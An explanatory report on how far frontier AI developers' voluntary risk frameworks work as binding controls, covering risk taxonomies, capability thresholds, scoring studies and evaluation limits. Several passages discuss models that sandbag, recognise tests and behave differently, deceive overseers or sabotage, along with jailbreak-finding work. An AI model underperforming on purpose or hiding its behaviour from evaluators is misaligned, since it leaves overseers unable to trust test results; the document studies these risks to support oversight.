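# How well voluntary risk frameworks at frontier AI developers work as binding controls

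## What a risk framework is, and when it counts as a binding control

A risk framework is a published policy in which a frontier AI developer explains how it identifies, assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its own models. Frontier developers are companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its a Frontier Safety Framework. Anthropic (2023), which wrote the first one, defined catastrophic risks as those in which an AI model directly causes thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Whether these frameworks change what the companies do or only describe it is an open question.

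Most frameworks start from a risk taxonomy, which is a list of hazards, or possible sources of severe harm, such as a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon. For each hazard, the developer usually describes a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it must respond. The response consists mainly of safeguards, which are measures that reduce the chance or size of harm, such as a filter against misuse or protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers needed to run a copy). The risk that remains with safeguards in place is the residual risk. A company that states a risk tolerance says how much residual risk it will accept, ideally as a probability and a severity.

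Some developers add a pause commitment, which is a promise to stop training or releasing models until the required safeguards exist. Some add a competitor clause, which lets them lower their safeguards, or not raise them, because of what rivals do. A framework may also cover internal deployment, meaning the use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems, whether or not the developer also releases the model publicly.

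The second version of OpenAI's framework (April 2025) contains a rule in the typical form. OpenAI writes that "We do not deploy models that reach a High capability threshold" until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High when it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with what they could do with the tools of 2021. The rule has a condition (High capability), a response (safeguards) and an order (safeguards before release). The words "meaningful" and "sufficiently" are vague, and OpenAI decides what they mean.

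That wording appears in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR sorts the contents of twelve frameworks into nine elements. All twelve include some safeguards on release, some intention about oversight and some plan for updating the text. Eleven cover the security of model weights. Only nine have capability thresholds, nine give conditions for holding back a release, and eight for halting development. METR counts an element as present however weak it is.

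*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) defines such policies more strictly, as advance commitments to safety measures that apply once a model crosses a specified threshold of dangerous capability. By METR's count, a quarter of the frameworks (those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA) lack the thresholds that would make them conditional rules.

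### How the documents spread

METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed the idea of these frameworks in 2023 and advised Anthropic on its policy, which came out on 19 September of that year. OpenAI followed with a beta version in December, according to *Scaling AI Safely*, an early 2024 assessment by the Federation of American Scientists. Google DeepMind had a framework by the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. The first edition of METR's comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), covers only these three developers' policies.

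At the AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge to publish a risk framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025. Each company would define the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless the company mitigates it. In the extreme case, according to the UK government's press release, a company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risk below that point.

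A public promise with a deadline can apparently get companies to publish a risk framework, though the Seoul pledge did not get all its signatories to. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) records that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled in 2025, to at least twelve. METR counted twelve in both March and December, so almost all of that growth came in the first three months of the year. Nine of the twelve frameworks came after the Seoul pledge. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) names six signatories that had published nothing, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. DeepSeek and Alibaba had neither signed the pledge nor published a framework.

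### Three senses of "binding"

In its first policy, Anthropic predicted that its security and release commitments for more dangerous models would be "difficult, binding constraints". No AI statute backed them at the time. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement prompted by the British government's interest in such policies, described the rules as ones the company was "unilaterally adopting". People who call a company's self-imposed rules "binding" tend to switch between three meanings of the word.

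A rule can be legally binding, meaning that a regulator or court can penalise a breach. California's Senate Bill 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, or face fines of up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still unclear what would count as a violation. The developer also still writes the framework it must follow.

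A rule can also bind inside the company, when someone will stop staff who try to get around it. Anthropic's 2023 policy provided for this by creating a Responsible Scaling Officer, who reported to the board each quarter and had to list any implementation failures, and by requiring board approval for changes to the text. Such internal controls can have considerable force, but the company that created them can also revoke them, as Anthropic showed when it dropped its unilateral pause commitment in February 2026.

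Finally, a rule can bind through reputation, when a company that breaks it would lose the trust of customers, recruits or governments. The Federation of American Scientists called the early promises to test and to pause "costly signals" of seriousness, but insisted that unilateral commitments cannot replace public policy. Stelling and colleagues cite research finding that companies often respond to public ratings, particularly where their standing affects hiring or relations with regulators. But a breach can only damage a company's reputation if people hear about it and recognise it, which is difficult when the rule is vague. The Federation's example was Anthropic's early threshold of a "substantial" increase in the risk of misuse. Reasonable people will disagree about what is substantial, and a developer that finds the safeguards expensive has a motive to interpret the word in its own favour.

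A rule's legal status does not determine whether it constrains a developer in practice. An internal rule with no legal standing may stop a launch that a vague statutory duty would allow. A binding control, as the term is used here, is a rule that specifies in advance what must happen under stated conditions, and that the people it restrains cannot set aside secretly or without significant consequences. Those consequences can come from the law, from authority within the company or from damage to its reputation.

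### Five questions

ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management, defines a control as any measure that maintains or modifies a risk, and warns that a control may not have the effect people assume. Auditors distinguish preventive controls, which act before something goes wrong (a second signature on a large payment), from detective controls, which reveal it afterwards (a check of the accounts against the bank statement). A threshold that holds back a release is a preventive control. It needs detective controls as well, because the people who operate it usually also want to release the model.

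Applied to frameworks, the definition of a binding control breaks down into five questions.

1. Can an outsider tell when the condition is met? Anthropic's 2023 policy has an example of each answer. Its threshold for autonomous replication was a 50% success rate on a list of tasks in an appendix, which another tester with access to the model could try to reproduce. Its threshold for misuse was the "substantial" increase in risk, which leaves the tester arguing about a word.

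2. Is the response fixed in advance? Under the same policy, if a test came out positive and the required security was missing, Anthropic had to pause training and study the danger. If its staff then concluded that the test had been too cautious, they could write a new test, amend the policy and carry on. The stop was fixed and the restart was largely a matter of judgement.

3. Can someone outside the project stop it? The candidates are a risk officer, a board, an auditor or a regulator. The power has to be a power to stop: a committee that only advises fails here, however expert it is, if the executives may proceed without it.

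4. Would a breach be noticed? This is the detective part. Anthropic planned a channel for anonymous reports from staff, and promised to publish test results "where possible". Outsiders mostly depend on the system card, the document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards, and there the developer is reporting on itself.

5. Does a breach or a rewrite cost anything? Rewrites belong in the question because a company that amends a rule the day before it applies can then comply with it perfectly. Anthropic's requirement to record changes in the public text before acting on them made a rewrite visible, which is some way short of making it expensive.

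A good answer to one question does not make up for a bad answer to another. A precise threshold with no fixed response lets a company measure a risk but doesn't commit it to act. If the response is strict but the threshold is vague, the company can delay the response by putting off a finding that the threshold has been crossed.

One argument against demanding firm answers to all five questions is that rules a company fixes too early may be the wrong ones. Nobody had built the models that the 2023 policy tried to govern, and Anthropic compared the exercise to building an aeroplane in flight. ISO 31000 allows for this by having an organisation set its criteria for acceptable risk before it assesses the risk, then review them as it learns. That order matters for a binding control. A company may revise its criteria between assessments because it has learned something, but if it revises them after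 seeing an awkward result, outsiders cannot tell whether it did so for that reason or because the old criteria were inconvenient.

### The test for influence

A framework could pass all five questions and still change nothing, because the company would have behaved the same way without it. A framework influences a decision only if the decision the company makes with it in force (D₁) differs from the one it would have made at the same moment without it (D₀). Only D₁ actually happens, so D₀ can't be observed directly.

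In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger safeguards on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon, according to Bengio and colleagues. The companies' risk frameworks may have led them to do this, but they might well have added the same safeguards without the frameworks, because they feared lawsuits or governments or because their own scientists were alarmed. The launches alone don't show which explanation is right.

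Several other things make it hard to tell whether a framework changed what a company did. The managers who approve a framework are often the ones who later decide about the model, so a cautious company will tend to have both a cautious framework and cautious conduct, even if neither caused the other. A framework can also work without outsiders noticing. If engineers build safeguards a year early because they expect a model to reach a threshold, the safeguards are ready when it does, and outsiders see only a normal release on schedule. A company can also achieve full compliance by rewriting a rule so that it no longer requires anything. The records that could settle the question, such as drafts, objections and minutes of the meeting where someone wanted to release the model, stay inside the company.

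The remaining evidence is indirect. The most informative cases are those in which the rule conflicted with the company's commercial interest, since a company would have complied anyway if doing so didn't hurt its business. It also helps to compare developers that have similar models but different rules, and to look at when a company edited its framework. None of this is conclusive, because a company can attribute a delay to its framework when it wanted the delay for another reason.

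### What the SaferAI study measured

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, addressed the more tractable question of how much the documents commit the companies to. They assessed twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria fall into four dimensions of equal weight. On each criterion, a company could score from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, and a firm "we will" earned more than "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring and two more reviewed it. The team published its reasoning for all 780 scores.

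| Dimension | What it covers | Median | Best company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Known hazards, the search for unknown ones, how harm would come about | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk tolerance, thresholds, measures of whether safeguards work | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards and continued monitoring | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
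| Risk governance | Who decides, who challenges, who audits, what becomes public | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

Overall scores range from 34% for Anthropic and 33% for OpenAI down to 8% for Cohere, and eight of the twelve companies scored 20% or less. The absolute scores deserve little weight because the researchers describe the benchmark as aspirational, and it comes from industries that had decades to develop their practices. Anthropic's score is for the May 2025 version of its framework, which the company has since replaced. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third with 24%, as the study discloses.

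The peer ceiling is the score of an imaginary company that adopts, on each criterion, the best provision that any of the twelve has already published. At 54%, it is three times the median, so much of what the typical framework lacks is feasible to write. The gap is widest in governance, where companies could copy older industries' use of boards, risk officers and auditors. In risk analysis even the ceiling is only 39%, which suggests that some of the methods don't exist yet. The ceiling should be read with caution because on 16 of the 65 criteria the top score belongs to a company outside the five leading developers. As Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, a company may find it easier to make an ambitious promise when it faces less pressure to carry it out.

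The study's main limit is that it scores companies' documents rather than their conduct, so a company can rank higher or lower than its practices warrant. For example, xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, then released its model Grok 4 without a system card. The criteria also don't measure quality, so a developer can earn a good mark for defining a threshold even if it is set so high that a dangerous model would stay below it. The researchers concede that without independent audits, outsiders cannot tell whether a company does more or less than it writes.

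## Risk taxonomies and what they leave out

A capability threshold can hold back a release only if the developer has listed the hazard. OpenAI has the most explicit test for inclusion. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI puts a capability on its main list only if the danger it poses is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible.

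OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three hazards that meet its five criteria, which it calls Tracked Categories: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. For each one, OpenAI staff write a threat model, an account of how the capability could lead to severe harm, and the Safety Advisory Group approves it. OpenAI then sets thresholds, tests new models against them, and must apply safeguards if a model crosses one. Hazards that don't meet the five criteria can become Research Categories. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, also from OpenAI, names five: long-range autonomy, sandbagging (a model deliberately underperforming on tests), autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI is developing threat models and tests for these, but they have no thresholds, so no test result requires OpenAI to hold a model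 back.

Other developers select risks differently. Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then works out the minimum abilities a model would need to cause it. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario that could end in catastrophe. Anthropic restricts its framework to catastrophic risks. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's guide to one of its Risk Reports, points out that this excludes matters such as mass job losses. Since version 3.0 (2026), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has also required each Risk Report to state how the company chose the threats it assessed. All four companies decide for themselves whether their products raise a hazard worth listing.

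### Six lists compared

The table covers five leading developers and Naver, a smaller South Korean one. "Threshold" means the developer sets a capability threshold or a test score for the hazard, and "Named" means the developer names the hazard but sets neither. The Anthropic row follows version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, and the OpenAI row follows OpenAI's April 2025 framework. The other four rows are based on METR's December 2025 comparison, so they don't include any changes those companies made in 2026.

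| Developer | Biological and chemical | Cyber | Automated AI research | Sabotage or loss of control | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Threshold | – | Threshold | Threshold | – |
| OpenAI | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Named | – |
| Google DeepMind | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Meta | Threshold | Threshold | – | – | – |
| xAI | Threshold | Threshold | – | Threshold | – |
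| Naver | Named | – | – | Named | – |

Developers agree most about biological and chemical weapons, which appear in eleven of the twelve frameworks that METR compared. Six cover automated AI research, and only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA cover manipulation. Cohere, the only company that leaves out biological and chemical weapons, lists more common harms: malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code.

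Two cells marked "Threshold" can represent very different rules. xAI says it "may utilize" its numerical thresholds. Anthropic promises to maintain filters, access controls and security for its threshold on basic biological and chemical weapons, but for its threshold on misaligned systems (models that pursue aims their developers did not intend), it mainly promises to describe the models, the monitoring and the overall risk in its Risk Reports.

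Developers can also use the threshold for one hazard to trigger safeguards against another that has no threshold of its own. OpenAI does not track misalignment as a category, but it requires safeguards against it once a model reaches the cybersecurity threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical reading of the 2025 text, points out that no other category triggers those safeguards. A model that was poor at hacking but good at deceiving its overseers would apparently not trigger them.

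### Why the lists changed

OpenAI's first framework listed persuasion as a tracked hazard. The company removed it in April 2025, saying it would instead handle persuasion through its Model Spec (the document that sets out how its models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion was no longer even a Research Category. He accepted that society has to deal with many aspects of the problem, but did not think this excused OpenAI.

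He seems right that something was lost. OpenAI's other measures deal with how models behave and how customers use them. As the company describes them, none requires it to measure how persuasive a new model is before release, or to withhold the model if the result is alarming.

Google DeepMind did the opposite five months later, adding harmful manipulation to version 3.0 of its framework in September 2025. METR describes the threat behind such categories as malicious actors using a model to manipulate people on a large scale, for example to interfere in an election. OpenAI's limits on campaigning target much the same threat. The two companies appear to agree that the danger exists but to disagree about whether a capability threshold is the right way to address it.

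OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union, does cover harmful manipulation, along with loss of control, cyber and weapons risks. This list is now longer than the one OpenAI uses for its own release rules, which are in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks, and that document contains the High and Critical thresholds.

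Anthropic rewrote its list in February 2026. It split biological and chemical weapons into novel and non-novel ones, added sabotage by AI models, and removed radiological and nuclear weapons. It also removed its references to cyber operations, which it had kept under "active assessment" but never made a formal category. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that the new policy does not explain the removals. They suggest that Anthropic may have come to think these hazards are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

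A change in Anthropic's definition of catastrophe may be part of the answer. In 2023, Anthropic counted hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as catastrophic. Its 2026 policy uses the term for the most severe harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". A cyberattack that shut down a country's power grid or payment system for weeks could meet the 2023 definition but not the new one. This is an inference from the two definitions, and Anthropic may have had other reasons.

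Anthropic still regards cyberattacks as a possible catastrophe, although its own policy has no threshold for them. A proposal it hosts on its website for legal duties on AI developers gives priority to catastrophic risks in four areas: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control and automated research.

Anthropic started working on sabotage risk before it added sabotage to its list of hazards. The company had been finding it harder to rule out that its models had crossed an earlier threshold for automating AI research. Crossing that threshold would require it to explain how it was dealing with misalignment. So when it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future model that was clearly more capable. It published the report for Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026, two weeks before sabotage became a category.

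### Looking for hazards that nobody has listed

Developers cannot set thresholds for hazards they have not thought of, yet most of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored near zero on searching for unknown risks. The median score for risk identification as a whole was 16%, and a company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 47%.

The main way to search for risks that a taxonomy leaves out is open-ended red-teaming. In ordinary red-teaming, testers act as attackers with a set goal, such as getting past a model's bioweapons filter, while in open-ended red-teaming they look for anything the model does that could cause serious harm, including combinations of abilities that seem harmless separately. For this to work as part of a framework, the company also has to say who receives the findings and how a finding can lead to a new risk category.

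Companies can also model threats by starting from a harm and working out the steps that lead to it. Meta's framework, as METR quotes it, takes this approach. One outcome Meta wants to prevent is the spread of known, medium-impact biological and chemical weapons to people with low or moderate skills. It breaks this outcome into scenarios. In one, small groups acquire enough scientific and operational ability to complete complex workflows. In another, they can consistently carry out complex laboratory protocols. Each scenario gives the company something to test. Working through the steps may also reveal a route to the harm that nobody had considered, but it is less likely to reveal a new kind of harm, because the exercise starts from one already on the list.

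Anthropic has done a lot of threat modelling for misalignment. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out specific pathways by which a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe and assesses the risk from each. One of the eight claims in its argument is that "Threat modeling is sufficient". This claim is hard to check, because the best evidence against it would be a pathway nobody has thought of yet.

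Stelling and colleagues attribute the low scores to the frameworks' focus on predefined categories, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and their lack of any process for detecting new threats. The if-then form of the rules probably encourages this, since a company has to identify a danger before it can write a rule for it. Even after a new danger is discovered, OpenAI can make it no more than a Research Category if nobody can yet measure it, because it fails one of the company's five entry criteria.

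Older industries filled gaps in their risk lists partly by learning from accidents. Stelling and colleagues warn that AI developers may not be able to do the same, because some harms could be global or irreversible the first time they happen.

In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests it had specified in advance, partly because they "may miss emerging risks", and began to require an argument that each model was sufficiently far from its thresholds. This helps when a model approaches a known threshold in an unexpected way, but it doesn't address hazards that have no threshold.

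The near-zero scores may make the companies look worse than they are, since the study would give no credit to a developer that lets its testers explore freely without having promised to.

### What naming a hazard achieves

Some hazards are too poorly understood for a company to set a sensible threshold, but naming them might still do some good. The company could then be led to run tests, assign staff and publish what it finds, even if it adopts no rule about releases.

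There is reasonable evidence that a company's list directs its work. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks (ways of getting a model past its safeguards) at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. The goal covered only filters against chemical and biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built an automated system, compared the results with bounties it ran between April and September, and reached the goal on 6 October, nearly three months early. Anthropic judged its own success, but it did put people to work on a hard research problem that followed from its list.

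Listing a hazard can also lead a developer to disclose embarrassing facts. Anthropic's policy requires each Risk Report to cover noteworthy lapses in its safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse disclosed in the August report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the bioweapon filters did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors give feedback on models. Around 50,000 people had this access, and they were vetted by outside vendors, many of which lacked adequate screening. If biological weapons had not been on the list, the policy would not have required Anthropic to report on those filters. But the lapse occurred even though biological weapons were on the list, with a threshold and required safeguards, for the whole eleven months.

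Both examples concern a hazard that has a threshold, so they may make naming a hazard look more effective on its own than it is. Anthropic's handling of cyber risk is a better test. In February 2026 its framework stopped naming cyber risk, which it had previously named without a threshold, and Anthropic continued to test for it and restrict it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports a trial in which Claude Opus 5.5 attempted ten multistage cyber operations five times each. With the safeguards for ordinary users, Anthropic's filters blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With the safeguards for approved defenders, they blocked 46. With those for approved attack-simulation teams, they blocked none, and the model completed 34.

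According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic kept a model out of general release because of its hacking ability until stronger safeguards were ready. The company also tracks several kinds of misuse that its framework leaves out. Of the seven areas of harm covered in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which include cyber operations, influence operations and conventional weapons, only biological misuse corresponds to a hazard on the framework's list.

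The framework requires no action on an unlisted hazard, but the company may well act on it for other reasons. Outsiders mostly lose the company's reasoning about the hazard. For each listed threat, Anthropic has to estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and say whether the relevant threshold has been crossed. The August Risk Report spends about sixty pages on misalignment alone but has no equivalent core analysis for cyber. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, called this exclusion odd. He understood the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own, but thought that in practice Anthropic needed to deal with them.

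OpenAI's framework has a threshold for cyber capabilities but none for autonomous replication, which is only a Research Category. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its coming model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber capabilities, a conclusion it had come to the night before. If the tests had instead shown that Astra was unexpectedly good at copying itself to other computers, OpenAI's staff might have been just as worried, but they would have had no threshold to declare met, and the framework would have left the company free to decide what to do next.

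## How capability thresholds are set and judged

OpenAI was able to announce that Astra might have reached its Critical cyber threshold because its staff had described that level of ability in advance. A capability threshold depends on how much harm a company will accept, and someone then has to decide whether a particular model has crossed it. Companies usually publish the threshold without the reasoning that would justify setting it at that level.

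### From a risk tolerance to a verdict

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) lays out most of the chain, drawing on practice in aviation and nuclear power. SaferAI later based its scoring of the twelve frameworks on this paper.

A company first sets a risk tolerance, preferably expressed as probability multiplied by severity over a period of time. If it can't quantify the severity, it can set a maximum probability for an event described in words. The paper's example is a maximum 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

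A risk model then estimates how likely each step of a threat model is. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation do this with event trees, which trace the consequences of a failure, and fault trees, which trace its possible causes. AI developers have much less data, so Campos and colleagues suggest surveying experts. Developers might ask a panel which hacking task an AI model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's odds of getting malware into a large company by ten percentage points.

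Tasks chosen in this way can form a test. The score on that test is a key risk indicator, a measurable proxy for the risk, and the capability threshold is a particular value of that score. Campos and colleagues pair each key risk indicator with a key control indicator, which measures how well the safeguards work and could be, for example, the number of jailbroken conversations per month. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach a set value, and if the company can't get it there, it must stop development until it can.

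Fixing any two of risk tolerance, capability and safeguards determines the third. According to Campos and colleagues, few safeguards exist in practice against the worst risks, and a developer mostly has to take these as given and vary how capable a model it builds.

Developers should also set the trigger some distance below the dangerous level, because models improve between rounds of testing. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for a sixfold buffer, measured in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). A year later, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish that buffer, and that its techniques could not give confident predictions of this kind. It replaced the requirement with informal estimates of how further scaling would change the test results. The change was honest about the limits of the science, but it removed the only margin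 that an outsider could have checked.

At the end of the chain, somebody has to look at the results and decide whether the model has met the threshold.

### An invented example

Suppose that a new model, without safeguards, would help terrorists release a dangerous virus. All the figures here are invented. There are 0.02 attempts a year, or one every fifty years. With the model's help an attempt has a 5% chance of success, and a successful attack kills one million people. Without the model, nobody would succeed. The expected number of deaths per year is:

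0.02 × 0.05 × 1,000,000 = 1,000

If the company's tolerance is 10 expected deaths a year, its safeguards have to cut an attempt's chance of success by 99%. If its experts instead think that an attempt would succeed only 0.5% of the time, expected deaths fall to 100 a year, and safeguards that cut the chance of success by 90% are enough.

In general, if *a* is the number of attempts per year, *p* the chance that each succeeds, *D* the deaths from a success and *T* the tolerance, the required reduction is:

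*r* = 1 − *T* / (*a* × *p* × *D*)

Safeguards that are 90% effective let through ten times as many successful attacks as safeguards that are 99% effective. The choice between them depends on whether a terrorist with the model's help would succeed one time in twenty or one time in two hundred, and nobody has observed enough attempts to know.

The same arithmetic can produce a capability threshold. If the best available safeguards cut the chance of success by 95%, the most dangerous model the company can release is one that raises that chance to 1% before safeguards, because 0.02 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 1,000,000 = 10. The company would look for laboratory tasks that a model can complete only if it is about that useful. If it expected the model's usefulness to double before the next round of tests, it would set the trigger at 0.5%.

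A company that publishes none of these figures can release the original model with either set of safeguards and comply with its framework. If it picks the 90% safeguards, a critic who believes the 5% estimate will calculate 100 expected deaths a year, ten times the tolerance in the example. But the company never stated a tolerance, so the critic can't show that it broke a rule.

All twelve companies in the SaferAI study scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Stelling and colleagues found that their frameworks often rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition for them.

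### Verbal and numerical thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) defines in words its threshold for the better-known kinds of biological and chemical weapons. A model meets it if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. To take a hypothetical case, raising the chance of success from almost nothing to 0.5% might count as significant help, and so might raising it to 5%. But the wording has the advantage of covering kinds of help that the testers did not think of when they wrote their questions.

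xAI has tried numbers. Its August 2025 framework set two conditions for release: that a model answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about dangerous biology and chemistry, and that it lie in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a benchmark of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Another tester with access to the model and the questions could check both, which is more than anyone can do with "significantly". (xAI committed itself only loosely to using them.)

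Neither number is a good measure of harm. The answer rate measures how often the model refuses, so it is closer to what Campos and colleagues call a control indicator than to a measure of capability. It also doesn't account for users who keep trying. If every rephrasing of a question had an independent 1 in 20 chance of getting through, a user who tried twenty times would have about a 64% chance of getting an answer. It is also hard to see why a model would be safe to release if it lies in 49% of cases on MASK but not if it lies in 51%.

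A benchmark score is meaningful only if it is connected to an outcome that people care about. In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a developer whose model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, must maintain a specified level of security to keep the chance of causing $500 million in damage below 1% a year. The score is easy to obtain. It is harder to show that a model with that score and that level of security would keep the risk below 1%, and Campos and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that current methods make such links difficult to establish.

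A company can also make a verbal threshold more specific without using a score. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) applied its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons to models that could "significantly help" threat actors, for example moderately resourced teams with expert backing. In May, Anthropic changed this to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. This gives testers a better question to answer, namely whether a well-funded team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

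The new threshold also tests for something different, so the result for a given model can change. The Next Web reports that, according to Anthropic's August Risk Report, the company's models may give significant uplift to relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold. Significant uplift was most of what the April threshold required, but it might not have been enough, because the April text also required potential damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The new threshold requires only comparable or worse damage. Anthropic therefore raised the required level of ability and lowered the required level of harm, and the net effect is hard to judge from outside the company.

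### Why test results don't settle the question

Tests are better at showing that a model is below a threshold than that it is above one. If a model fails tasks that are clearly easier than the dangerous ones, it is clearly below the threshold. Passing those tasks doesn't show that it can do the dangerous ones, so staff then have to write harder tests or argue from other evidence. Anthropic has reached this point with some of its tests. The Next Web reports that by August 2026 its clearest evaluations had saturated, meaning they no longer registered gains in capability.

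A low score may also mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought it was unlikely to have substantially understated its models' abilities. These techniques can raise scores a lot. For example, a hypothetical model that solves a task 20% of the time on one attempt will solve it at least once in ten independent attempts about 89% of the time. The 89% figure is the relevant one for an attacker who can recognise a correct answer.

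Campos and colleagues want testers to try to establish an upper bound on what a model can do, putting in as much effort as someone trying to misuse it would. They also want the tests repeated during training and after release, because better prompting or new tools can make a model more capable without further training.

Models may also notice that they are being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will look safe in testing however it behaves elsewhere, and one that deliberately underperforms will appear to be below a threshold it has crossed. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic lists as limitations of its misalignment analysis that its models may recognise tests more often, and have stronger covert capabilities, than it believes. More testing of the same kind can't fully resolve either concern, because the results would be open to the same doubts.

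Campos and colleagues argue that once models pass a certain level of ability, developers will have to stop relying on what a model cannot do and show affirmatively that it won't cause harm. As of early 2025, they knew of no method that could give a high level of assurance of this for large language models.

Anthropic has largely accepted that judgement is unavoidable. In 2024 it replaced its prespecified tests with a requirement for arguments. It acknowledges the drawback in its current policy, which is that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

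### The changing threshold for AI research

In October 2024, Anthropic added a threshold for automating AI research, for systems that could significantly advance AI development. In March 2025, it split the threshold in two. The lower one, AI R&D-4, covered models that could fully automate entry-level AI research, and the upper one covered models that could dramatically speed up AI progress.

Anthropic found this lower threshold increasingly hard to rule out, starting with Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. On 10 February 2026, it added that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like", but still concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold.

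Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy, and it has edited the research threshold twice since.

| Date | Version | What meets the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 2.0 | A model that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | 2.1 | Lower threshold: a model that can fully automate entry-level AI research. Upper threshold: a model that can dramatically accelerate AI progress |
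| February 2026 | 3.0 | AI that compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2026 | 3.1 | Models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or a rate of AI progress double what Anthropic would expect without AI's contribution |
| July 2026 | 3.4 | As in April, but progress must also be double the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed significantly |

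The April edit clarified the February text, which could mean either that AI had doubled researchers' productivity or that it had doubled the overall rate of progress. Anthropic said it meant the overall rate, which is much harder to double. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate would fit two such years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve that, because progress also depends on other things, such as computing power.

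The choice of reading made a large difference. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports on an eleven-week investigation that METR published in November 2026. Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that they were, on average, around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. These informal self-reports are probably too high, but even if they were several times too high, a threshold based on doubled productivity would have been met.

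Anthropic's descriptions of the April edit differ slightly. On its update page, the company says the change did not significantly affect the substance of the policy. In the policy's changelog, it mentions "some substantive changes" to the threshold, made to better reflect what it had intended.

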